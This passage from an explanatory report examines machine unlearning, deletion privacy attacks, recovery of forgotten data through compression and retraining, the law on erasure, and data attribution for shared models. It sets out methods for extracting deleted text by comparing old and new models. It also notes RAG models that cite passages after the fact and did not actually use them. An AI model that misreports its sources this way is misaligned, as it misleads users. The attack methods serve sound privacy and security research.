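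This approach reduces accuracy. With hand-designed filters, the model classified only 49% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories. Replacing the filters with a large public model raised this to 98%, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the public model's training data. A hospital might accept that limit. It could freeze a public language model and train only a last layer on its notes, for example to flag patients at risk of sepsis, and then delete any patient's data exactly. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test language models, and a last layer can learn much less from the notes than a full expert.

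The stored sums are essential because a finished model may not contain enough information for an exact deletion. Suppose a model stores only the longest stay in a hospital. It stores 9 whether the stays were 4 and 9 days or 6 and 9 days. If the patient who stayed 9 days withdraws their record, the correct value is 4 in the first case and 6 in the second, but the model has no information to distinguish the two cases. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove similar limits for several standard learning methods in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*. They conclude that a model designed to delete records without access to the remaining data may have to memorise more than it otherwise would. For a hospital, the extra memorisation makes withdrawal easier but also makes leaks more likely.

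A different approach reserves a small part of the network for each owner. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) starts from a published rule, such as one that lets spacecraft engineers run a transistor at up to 80% of its rated voltage. For a part rated at 90 volts, this allows 72. A company whose tests show that the part fails just above 65 volts can submit an exception. A neutral body calculates the new weights from the exception and writes them into that company's units.

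To withdraw, the neutral body puts back the old weights, which restores the model bit for bit. The edit replaces weights instead of adding to them because, with rounding, adding a number and then subtracting it may not return exactly the original. In tests on synthetic data with 30 records per company, the edited model was right 96.6% of the time, against 91.7% for the published rule. However, O'Hare concedes that a simple table of exceptions beside the rule would make the same decisions. The largest network tested had about 21,000 weights, far fewer than a language model has. Withdrawal also can't make the other companies forget the exception, which they have already read.

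### Comparing the model before and after

Suppose a clinic publishes the total number of days its patients have spent in hospital. The total is 520. One patient then withdraws her record, the clinic deletes it completely, and the published total becomes 470. The deletion lets anyone who saw both totals work out that she spent 50 days in hospital, which neither total reveals alone.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the same effect. They trained 256 small classifiers that overfitted their data, deleted a random tenth of the records from each, and tried to identify the deleted records. The attack did no better than guessing with only the new model, but with both the old and new models it scored 0.953 for a batch of 250 deletions and 0.9998 for a single deletion. Overfitting makes deleted records easier to identify than they would be in a well-trained model, but the results also show that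 batching deletions gives little protection. Hiding who left would require adding noise, which they did not test.

The new model can still reveal what kind of data was removed. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified which category of images a developer had entirely removed, using only the model after the deletion. If one hospital supplied all of a consortium's cases of a rare disease, a sudden gap in the model's knowledge of that disease could likewise show that the hospital had left.

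Language models can leak the deleted text. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a set of documents, then trained them again from the same starting point without a tenth of the documents. Their attack scores each possible next token by

log P(old model) + (w − 1) × (log P(old model) − log P(new model))

where *w* sets how strongly to favour tokens that the deletion made less likely. Suppose a patient's note continues with "HIV". The old model gives "HIV" a probability of 0.2 and "flu" 0.3, and the new model gives them 0.02 and 0.3. The old model alone would choose "flu". With *w* = 2, the score ranks tokens by the square of the old probability divided by the new one, which is 2 for "HIV" and 0.3 for "flu", so the attack chooses "HIV". It ignores tokens that the old model considered extremely unlikely, which would otherwise produce nonsense.

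Wu and colleagues gave the attacker the first half of each deleted passage and counted how often it recovered the second half in full:

| Test set and model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama 2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
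| WMDP, Llama 2 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Deletion works well against someone who has only the new model, but it helps someone who also kept the old one extract more of the data, in two cases more than doubling the number of passages recovered. Where the old model had memorised a great deal, as Llama 2 had with MUSE, most of the leak comes from the old copy and the deletion adds little. The attacker needs the models' probabilities, so a service that returns only text would be harder to attack, though someone who had saved the old model's probabilities before the deletion could still use them.

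FlexOlmo makes this comparison easy because a user who can switch the hospital's expert on and off can use both models without waiting for the hospital to leave. A host that lets users choose their experts should therefore avoid also giving them token probabilities.

### People who did not ask for deletion

One person's withdrawal can expose another's data. Suppose a clinic publishes the median length of its patients' hospital stays, using the lower of the two middle values when the number of patients is even. If five patients stayed for 2, 4, 7, 9 and 12 days, it publishes 7. If the patient who stayed 12 days then withdraws, the median becomes 4, which is the stay of a patient who did not withdraw. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the median to show that exact deletion can cause this kind of harm.

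They also describe an attacker who contributes records in order to delete them. Suppose a system reports how many patient numbers occur 2, 5, 8 or 11 times and so on (any count that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3). To find out whether patient 17 is in the data, the attacker contributes three records with that number. The data then contains four such records if the patient was already there and three if not, so the system doesn't include patient 17 in its figure in either case. The attacker then deletes two of the records, which leaves two if the patient is there and one if not. The reported figure therefore rises only if the patient is there.

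Adding noise to each report makes this harder, but the attacker can ask about many patients at once and combine the results. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some tasks, a single report can protect everyone with differential privacy, yet an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting those records one at a time. The tasks are contrived, and nobody has shown such an attack on a language model. Still, the proof shows that matching a retrained model isn't enough to ensure privacy, especially in a consortium whose members can both contribute and delete data.

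Cohen and colleagues propose that a deletion should reveal nothing about the remaining data beyond what the first result and the deleted records already reveal. The clinic's new total, 470, meets this standard. It reveals nothing more about the other patients because anyone who knows the first total, 520, and the deleted value, 50, can calculate it.

Dropping a FlexOlmo expert also meets this standard for someone who already holds all the weights, because the other experts stay the same. For users who can only ask the model questions, each owner's departure may make the remaining owners' data easier to extract, because the remaining experts have more influence on each answer. In Shi and colleagues' extraction test, merging the mathematics expert with the others more than halved how much it leaked. They did not repeat the test after removing an expert.

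## Can a contribution be removed from shared weights?

FlexOlmo's host can delete a hospital's expert because nobody else's weights were trained on the hospital's notes. Most models have no such part to delete. In ordinary training and in federated learning, the notes change weights that every answer uses. The host could retrain the model without the notes, which would remove their influence exactly but is very expensive. Or it could try approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never trained on the notes. These methods can usually stop a model from giving the forgotten answers, but the answers are often easy to bring back. Several methods from 2026 resist some ways of recovering them.

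### Methods for making a model forget

An approximate method uses a forget set, which contains the hospital's notes, and a retain set, which contains other text that the model should still handle well. The host therefore needs the notes to remove their influence, which is a problem if it has already deleted its copy or never had one.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. It moves each weight to raise the loss on the notes:

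new weight = old weight + step size × gradient of the loss on the forget set

The loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the notes, and this damages the model's other abilities.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduces the damage by comparing the model with its earlier self. It minimises

−(2/β) × log σ(−β × log(new probability / original probability))

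where the probabilities are those the new and original models give to a whole passage, β is a setting, and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u). As Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, explain, the push on the weights fades as the passage becomes less likely. With β = 1, the push starts out as strong as in gradient ascent. It falls to 18% of that strength when the passage is a tenth as likely as before, and to 2% at a hundredth.

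Other methods edit the model's internal representations. RMU, a well-known example, chooses a random target and trains the model to move its hidden states for the notes towards it. It minimises

(distance from the target on forget text)² + α × (distance from the original hidden states on retain text)²

The later layers then receive meaningless input when the model processes the notes. The second term protects other knowledge, and developers often add a similar penalty to gradient ascent and NPO:

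total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The retain loss can be the ordinary training loss on the retain set or the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. A larger λ protects more of the model's other knowledge but makes forgetting harder.

### What TOFU and MUSE measure

TOFU, a standard benchmark, has 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them, then try to remove what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They can also train a comparison model without those authors to see how a model behaves when it has never seen the data. TOFU measures how closely the model's answers match the ones targeted for removal, how much probability it assigns to those answers, whether it assigns them more probability than altered versions, and how well it answers other questions.

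MUSE uses real text, from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. One score measures how much forgotten text the model copies, and another how well it answers questions about that text. A third measures its knowledge of the retain set. Di Gennaro and colleagues report these results for the books, using a model with 7 billion weights:

| Model | Copied text | Knowledge of forgotten text | Knowledge of retained text |
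|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.5 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 0 | 23.3 | 67.7 |
| RMU | 11.1 | 22.4 | 60.8 |

The retrained model can still answer some questions about the books, probably because its retain set is a fan encyclopedia about the same stories. Unlearning should therefore match the retrained model's score of 30.3, and a score of 0 isn't better. Gradient ascent and plain NPO destroyed the knowledge the model was meant to keep as well as the knowledge it was meant to lose, while the KL penalty preserved almost all of the former.

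Both benchmarks add the knowledge to be forgotten to a finished model through brief extra training. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) avoid them in *RepSelect* because, they argue, tests on recently inserted knowledge may overestimate how well forgetting lasts. This concern matters more to a publisher whose articles were in the original training data than to a hospital whose notes a developer used to adapt a finished model.

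### Suppressing an answer or removing what produced it

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-MMUnlearning* that a lower score on the forget set can reflect suppressed output or general damage instead of real removal. For example, if a model used to complete a patient's note with "HIV" and now completes it with "flu", the unlearning may have removed the association between the patient and HIV. Or it may have changed only the last layers, so that the model still represents the association internally but no longer expresses it. The benchmark scores could be the same in both cases.

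One way to check whether a model has forgotten something is to train a probe, a small program that reads the model's hidden states. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a probe for each layer on some of the questions and answers the model was meant to forget, then tested it on others, so that the probe couldn't have learned the test answers during its own training. Across several unlearning methods, the paper found that the models mostly kept the knowledge in their hidden states and suppressed it in the output.

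*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found something similar in image classifiers. After four methods had reduced accuracy on a forgotten category to almost zero, simple probes still recognised between 70% and 83% of its images. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe can learn to recognise cats from general features such as fur and ears, even in a model that has never seen a cat. A fair test compares the result with a probe of a model retrained without that category. Another method, SCRUB, came close to retraining on that test. The paper treats probing as a useful but incomplete check.

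Memorised text may leave a more specific trace. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) tested whether a probe could distinguish passages a model had memorised from similar passages it had not. The probe still had a perfect score of 1.000 after the researchers edited the weights to remove the passages, and scored 0.922 after they trained the model to imitate one that had never memorised them. The paper also introduces a method that leaves a new probe no better than chance at the model's middle layers, but defeating one type of probe doesn't prove that the passages are gone.

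A hospital also can't rely on later training to remove its notes from the weights. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model trained on a series of facts eventually could no longer answer questions about some of the earlier ones. Facts taught through repeated statements still kept about 69% of the log-probability increase from their original training.

Suppression may protect patients from users who can only ask the model questions, as long as rewording a question doesn't get around it. It offers much less protection against a host, or anyone else who has the weights and can change them.

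### Recovery through compression

Companies often compress models by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which leaves only 16 possible values. Compression rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size. Suppose the step is 0.1 and unlearning changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.28. Both values round to 0.3, so compression erases the change. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) explains that if this happens to enough weights, the model may behave much as it did before unlearning. With 8 bits, the steps are about 18 times smaller, so more of the changes survive.

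Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that unlearned models kept on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the MUSE news articles they were meant to forget, but about 54% after 4-bit compression. In models unlearned using gradient ascent and a KL penalty, compression raised the score for knowledge of those articles from 27.1 to 50.9, and the score for knowledge the models were meant to keep from 23.1 to 45.8. Compression seems to have undone much of the unlearning, including the damage unlearning did to other knowledge.

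The effect can be just as large for copied text. In Di Gennaro and colleagues' tests on the Harry Potter books, 4-bit compression raised the copying score from 0 to 49.2 for NPO with a KL penalty, and from 0 to 71.3 for SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO.

In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) go further and claim that forgetting, useful performance and resistance to 4-bit compression can't all be achieved together. They tested an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on TOFU, training small adapters while the rest of the model stayed fixed. They simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapters. In a separate test, they merged the adapters into the model and compressed it with real software. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten questions, so lower is better.

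| Method | Before compression | Simulated 4-bit | Merged, before compression | Merged, real 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 26.2% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain penalty | 0.8% | 15.1% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| SalUn, which changes selected weights | 1.1% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 0.9% |

The forgotten answers came back in the simulation but not under real 4-bit compression. The simulated 8-bit results are also suspicious. An NPO model that still answered 63.6% of the questions it was meant to forget scored 61.3% after 4-bit rounding and 0% after 8-bit rounding, although 8-bit rounding is finer and should have changed the model less.

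One of the paper's own results also contradicts the three-way trade-off. Khan and Sohel state that no configuration kept accuracy at or below 5% on forgotten questions, both before and after 4-bit rounding, and at or above 50% on retained questions. But one of three SalUn runs with its original settings scored 1.3% on forgotten questions before rounding, 4.4% after, and 56.4% on retained questions. The results support the weaker claim that no method they tested met all three conditions reliably. Their own method kept accuracy on forgotten questions below 5% at every level of compression, but it reduced accuracy on retained questions to 4.5%, so the model had lost almost everything it had learned from the dataset.

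*DurableUn* is therefore weak evidence about deployed models. The MUSE results are more convincing because they come from actual compression. Wang and colleagues saw similar recovery with three compression programs.

### Recovery through further training

A model that has never seen a patient's name can't learn it from unrelated text. If a model trained to forget the name produces it again after brief training on such text, the weights must still have contained it.

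Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested what kind of text restores forgotten answers. They made a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model forget ten TOFU authors, then trained some copies on other questions about those authors and the rest on questions asking for the full names of different authors. They then checked whether the models could again give the forgotten authors' full names when asked about, for example, an author born in Kuwait City.

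The questions with the same form restored more names for all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on these questions restored forgotten names, while updates on questions about the forgotten authors restored none, even though some of them contained the names. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than the other methods, but further training restored them completely.

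This is a problem for hospitals because clinical notes follow templates. If a consortium unlearned one hospital's discharge letters from its model and then trained the model on another hospital's letters, the shared format might bring back details from the first set. Yoon and colleagues suggest rewriting the text to be forgotten in many different forms before unlearning, which reduced such recovery and sped up unlearning.

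Even training on general text can restore unlearned knowledge. Khan and Sohel trained their unlearned models for 50 steps on 200 examples from a public collection of instructions. Accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from 2.8% to 43.6% after gradient ascent and from 1.1% to 22.2% after SalUn.

Training on the forgotten data itself is a harsher test, but the results need a baseline because any model can learn data it is given. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a retrained model as the baseline. Models unlearned with its method relearned the forgotten TOFU answers more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than the retrained model learned them. *BLADE* (2026) scored very well on TOFU, but reports that one training pass through the forget set weakened the unlearning achieved by both its own method and a leading rival.

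### Which methods resist recovery?

Chen and colleagues observe that researchers often test an unlearning method against only one or two kinds of attack. The newer methods need to be checked for this gap in testing.

| Method | Main idea | Recovery tests reported |
|---|---|---|
| MASC, by Di Gennaro and colleagues | Stop once forgotten tokens no longer dominate | 4-bit compression |
| Quantization-robust unlearning, by Wang and colleagues | Simulate rounding during unlearning | 4-bit compression with three programs |
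| FOM-UL, by Ranjan and colleagues | Make larger changes in fewer layers | 8-bit and 4-bit compression, adversarial prompts |
| RepSelect, by Sondej and colleagues | Avoid changes that further training easily reverses | Further training, example prompts, compression, attackers who know the method |

MASC compares the score of each token to be forgotten with the scores of the model's most likely alternatives. It lowers the token's score only while it is still well above theirs, and stops when few such tokens remain. This limits the chance of exact copying. If at least 90 tokens in a 100-token passage each have a probability of at most 0.5, the model's chance of reproducing the whole passage is at most 0.5⁹⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁷. The limit applies only to exact copying in response to the original prompt, so the model could still reveal a diagnosis in different words.

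On the Harry Potter books, MASC reduced copying to 0.9 and kept 65.3 of the original 69.1 points for retained knowledge. Compression to 4 bits left copying at 0.9. MASC did less well on news, where compression raised copying from 1.1 to 5.8 and knowledge of the forgotten articles from 19.4 to 28.8, still below the retrained model's 35.4 after compression. The bigger problem was the loss of retained knowledge, which unlearning had already cut from 54.9 to 23.1. MASC took 88 seconds on TOFU, compared with 305 to 983 seconds for the other methods.

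Wang and colleagues identify the weights most sensitive to rounding and round them temporarily during unlearning, so the model learns to forget despite the rounding. They also update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. Combined with gradient ascent and a KL penalty, the method reduced the compressed model's knowledge of the news it was meant to forget from 50.9 to 33.0, slightly below the 36.0 of a retrained and compressed model. Knowledge it was meant to keep also fell, from 45.8 to 38.9. This is a good result against compression, but it doesn't show whether the method would withstand further training.

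Ranjan and colleagues concentrate the changes in a few layers, so each change is more likely to be large enough to survive rounding. They report less recovery of the removed information than with competing methods after compression and under adversarial prompts, but claim no formal guarantee of erasure.

RepSelect has been tested against the widest range of attacks. Sondej and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the directions in which a model's hidden states vary most. In a test on hazardous biology, those directions represented common words and broad topics such as viruses, so changing them damaged other abilities. An attacker's further training also concentrated on these directions, so it easily reversed the unlearning. RepSelect weakens them in the gradient before changing the weights, which makes the changes more specific to the forgotten facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning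 Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation and reports that targeting directions with less variation made the unlearning harder to reverse on three datasets.

This table shows the average probability that an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model gave to each token of the correct answer in the biology test:

| Attack | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
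| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Training on similar hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| 4-bit compression | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |
| Training on unrelated text | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |

The comparison is weak evidence about whether NPO's forgetting lasts, because NPO had made the model forget hardly anything to begin with. Every method stopped once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount. RepSelect made the model forget much more within that limit, and the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 64.0% to 63.8%. Attackers who knew how RepSelect works did no better than those who simply trained the model further.

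RepSelect also beat the other methods after further training on facts about real people, the test closest to patient data. But the compression and unrelated-text results come from one model and one subject. The tests also don't include a model retrained without the facts, so they can't show how probable the answers would be if the model had never learned them. I would trust RepSelect more than the other methods to keep facts suppressed in weights that an attacker can download, but the tests don't establish that it removes a hospital's influence from the model.

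### Removing one hospital from a federated model

Subtracting a hospital's past updates fails in federated learning, as it does in ordinary training, because later updates depend on earlier ones. Suppose hospitals A and B train a model with a single weight, starting at 0. The best value is 8 for A's data and 0 for B's. In each round, each hospital moves the weight halfway towards the best value for its own data, and the server averages the results.

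| Round | Starting value | A returns | B returns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

A changed the weight by 4 and then by 3, and the averaging halved both changes, so A contributed 3.5. Subtracting this from the final value gives −0.5, but B training alone would have left the weight at 0. The error comes from B's second update, which lowered the weight by 1 to counteract A's influence and remains after A's updates are subtracted.

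FedEraser, a method from 2021, removes a hospital's contribution by replaying the training without that hospital. The server keeps all the hospitals' past updates, and when one withdraws, the others do a small amount of new training for each stored round. Each step takes its direction from the new training and its size from the old updates. This takes less computation than retraining from scratch but only approximates the result.

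Storing the updates also takes a lot of space and creates a privacy risk. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, one update takes up 14 gigabytes, so 100 rounds with ten hospitals would need 14 terabytes. Someone might use the stored updates to reconstruct patients' notes. Secure aggregation would prevent that by hiding each hospital's updates from the server, but then the server couldn't store or subtract them individually, which would make a hospital's contribution harder to remove.

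A departing hospital could instead run gradient ascent on its own notes and send back the adjusted weights. The server would not need the notes or the old updates. But the other hospitals would have to trust the departing hospital not to damage the model. Their next rounds of training, on similarly formatted notes, might also restore what that hospital had removed.

### Removal doesn't prevent similar outputs

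Even perfect removal may not give owners what they want. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Cooper and colleagues distinguish removing information from a model's training data from suppressing its outputs, and argue that neither can replace the other. A model trained without a document can still produce something very similar, because models generalise from related material. A filter that blocks an output does not change the model's weights.

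The MUSE results show how large the first gap can be. Retraining without the Harry Potter books is exact removal, but the model's score for knowledge of the books fell only from 47.1 to 30.3. If a hospital withdraws its treatment protocol, the model may reproduce most of it from other hospitals' notes. It may still infer that a patient has HIV if a doctor's question lists her medicines. A user can also reintroduce deleted information by pasting a deleted article into the prompt and asking for a summary.

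Cooper and colleagues also point out that unlearning can't by itself prevent misuse, because limiting what a model outputs doesn't control what people do with those outputs. They therefore warn policymakers not to treat unlearning as a general solution to privacy, copyright and safety problems. An owner that wants to end its data's influence on a model needs the data's contribution removed. If the owner also wants the model never to produce a certain text, it needs a filter as well, one that works for as long as the model is in use.

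### What the law requires

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people have their personal data erased in certain cases, for example when they withdraw the consent that justified its use and no other legal basis applies. The organisation holding the data must act "without undue delay", though there are exceptions, including for some scientific research. The right belongs to the person the data describes, such as a patient. A hospital that wants to withdraw its collection of patient data, or a publisher that wants to withdraw articles, has to rely on contracts or other laws, such as copyright.

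Article 17 of the GDPR doesn't mention model weights, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed them in Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting that data from it, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means somebody is reasonably likely to use. For a model with public weights, those means could plausibly include compression and brief further training, so passing a test on the uncompressed model might not be enough.

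The opinion also says that if a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, an authority can order the developer to erase part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate. The opinion mentions unlearning as something developers might consider when people report that a model has reproduced their data, but doesn't say that unlearning satisfies a request for erasure. No regulator appears to have accepted approximate unlearning as equivalent to deletion.

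US regulators have avoided this question by ordering companies to delete entire models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos, as well as certain photos and data derived from them. Deleting a model leaves no doubt about whether a contribution remains in its weights, but a consortium would lose every member's contribution because of a problem with one member's data.

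Owners who rely on a contract should read the deletion clause closely. In Houghton (2026), *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, the musicians' advocate Chris Castle warns that a promise to remove works from future training doesn't prove that an existing model has forgotten them. A hospital that wants a dependable right to withdraw its notes from shared weights would need a contract that requires retraining without them and specifies who pays.

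## Can an answer be credited to the data behind it?

A publisher that stays in a shared model may expect payment when its articles help to answer a question. A payment scheme has to define "help", and researchers use "attribution" to mean at least three things. A system can report which source it consulted while writing the answer. It can search the training data for text that resembles the answer. Or it can estimate which data caused the answer, meaning that the answer would have been different without it.

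The source a system cites, a source that contains the answer, and the source the model learned from can belong to different owners. Suppose a doctor asks about a drug's side effects, and the system retrieves a hospital's protocol and cites it. A journal article in the training data may contain the answer almost word for word, while the model learned the fact mainly from a third owner's textbooks. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish contributive attribution, which traces how training data shaped a model, from corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support an output. They add that the training examples with the most influence on a factual answer may not state the fact, and may only make certain kinds of names or relationships more likely.

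### Did the answer depend on the cited document?

A federated retrieval system can log which documents each owner supplied. The log shows that the language model received a passage, but the answer may not have depended on it. As *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) explains, a model that can answer without the passages can write its answer first, then search them for one that fits and cite it. The citation is correct because the passage supports the answer, even though the model didn't use the passage to write it.

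*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the model relied causally on the cited document. A tester can check this by changing the document. Suppose a hospital's protocol gives a maximum dose of 40 milligrams, and the tester changes it to 60. If the model still answers 40 and cites the protocol, it probably got the number from somewhere else.

Models may cite sources for superficial reasons. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced which parts of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model determine whether it adds a citation to a short factual answer. The decision relied heavily on simple cues, such as the same name appearing in both the answer and the document. A hospital could therefore receive credit for a note that merely mentions the right drug. Training may not correct this. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*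 examines three search agents trained with rewards for correct final answers and notes that none of the papers introducing them reported how many citations were faithful.

An unfaithful citation can still be worth paying for, since the doctor can check the answer against the protocol. But a contract that pays owners when their data causes an answer needs something like the test above. Removing each of ten retrieved documents in turn would take ten extra runs of the model per answer.

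### Why a router weight is not a share of the credit

The weights that FlexOlmo's router gives to active experts are not enough to divide a payment fairly. The layer multiplies each weight by the expert's output, so the weight alone doesn't measure how much the expert contributed. In the earlier example, the hospital's expert had a weight of 0.73 and the public expert 0.27. If the hospital's expert outputs 1 and the public expert outputs 10, they contribute 0.73 and 2.7, so most of the total comes from the expert with the smaller weight. And if every expert outputs 4, the layer's output is 4 whichever experts the router selects, so removing the hospital's expert would not change it.

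Weights also can't simply be added up across FlexOlmo's 32 layers, because a change in an early layer can alter the scores in later ones. The router mainly learns to recognise subjects, so a high weight is better evidence that the text resembles the hospital's documents than that the hospital's data determined the answer.

Paying by weight would also be easy to exploit, because each owner supplies its own row of the router. If the hospital doubled every number in its row, its score in the example would rise from 2.0 to 4.0 and its weight from 0.73 to 0.95. The host could prevent this trick by scaling all rows to the same length.

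The host can get a better measure by switching off the hospital's expert and running the question again. If the model gives the word "rash" a probability of 0.6 with the expert and 0.2 without it, the expert made a real difference to that answer. The comparison is exact if nobody has trained the model since the merge, and few other designs allow it without retraining.

### Searching the training data for the same words

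OLMoTrace, a tool from Ai2, finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. It uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow each position. To find the longest match for a phrase, the tool looks up where the phrase would fall in the index and checks the neighbouring entries, so it doesn't have to scan all the text.

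*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches 4.6 trillion tokens from 3.2 billion documents for text that matches a model's answer, taking about 4.5 seconds per answer on average. It keeps the longest matches with the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer. A language model rated the relevance of the top-ranked documents at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

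Liu and colleagues warn that a match in OLMoTrace does not show that the matched document caused the answer, or even supports it. If payments were based on these matches, an owner's income could depend on chance, because OLMoTrace picks ten documents at random when a phrase appears in more than ten.

Small changes in wording can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents share. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace did much worse than a tool designed for code. A reworded summary of a newspaper's investigation could likewise produce no useful match. Text matching therefore works best for verbatim copying, and many owners would rather prevent such copying than be paid for it.

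It also requires somebody to index all the training text, but a consortium that keeps notes inside hospitals has no central copy to index. Each hospital could search its own notes and report the matches, but it would then see the doctors' answers, and the other hospitals would have to trust its reports.

### Estimating influence from gradients

Influence functions estimate what would happen to an answer if one training record counted slightly more or less. Nautival (2026), in *Traceprop*, gives the standard formula:

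influence of record *i* on answer *z* ≈ −∇L(z)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(i)

Here ∇L(z) and ∇L(i) are the gradients of the loss on the answer and on the training record. *H*, the Hessian, measures the curvature of the training loss, or how quickly its gradient changes as the weights move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the record's gradient into the distance the weights would move before the other records' gradients balanced it. A negative result means counting the record more heavily in training would lower the loss on the answer, so the record helped.

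Suppose a model has a single number, *w*, and predicts that every patient will stay in hospital for *w* days. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is *w* minus the true length and the curvature is 1. If 100 training records average 5 days, training sets *w* to 5. For a new patient who stays 6 days, the gradient is 5 − 6 = −1. For a training record of 9 days, it is 5 − 9 = −4. The influence is −(−1) × 1 × (−4) = −4.

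Dividing by −100, the negative of the number of records, gives an estimated rise in loss of 0.04 if the record is removed. Retraining on the other 99 records gives an average of 4.96 and an actual rise of 0.041, so the estimate is very close.

The estimate is much less accurate for all of an owner's records together. Suppose one hospital supplied half of the records, with an average stay of 7 days, and the rest average 3. The estimates for the hospital's 50 records add up to a predicted increase in loss of 1 if all of them are removed. In fact, *w* would fall to 3 and the loss would rise from 0.5 to 4.5, an increase of 4. The formula assumes a tiny change, so it is inaccurate when half the data is removed. Matlin and colleagues likewise caution that scores for individual documents don't add up to the effect of a group.

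For a language model with a billion weights, *H* would have a billion times a billion entries, so practical methods approximate it. TRAK and LoGra, two widely used methods, first compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a single best set of weights, which rarely happens with large networks.

Trajectory-based methods avoid that assumption by following the training run step by step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, start from this estimate of how much the loss on an answer would rise if training had skipped a record at one step:

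rise in loss ≈ η × ∇L(z)ᵀ × [product of (I − ηₜHₜ) over all later steps] × ∇L(i)

The step size is η, and *I* stands for leaving the weights unchanged. The answer's gradient uses the model's final weights, while the record's gradient uses the weights from the step that trained on the record. The product in the middle tracks how later training strengthens or weakens the record's effect. In a model with one weight, a curvature of 1 and a step size of 0.1, each later step multiplies the effect by 0.9. A record used two steps before the end keeps 81% of its effect, and one used 50 steps before the end keeps about 0.5%. If a scheme paid owners by this measure, their income could depend on when the host happened to use their data.

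### Checking estimates against retraining

Deng and colleagues checked such estimates by repeating training with a record left out at one step and comparing the rankings. They found the largest correctable error came from assuming the wrong training method. Existing formulas assume each step follows the plain gradient, but developers normally use AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. The table shows how well the estimated ranking of records matched the true one, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order.

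| Model and data | Step size | Formula for plain steps | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

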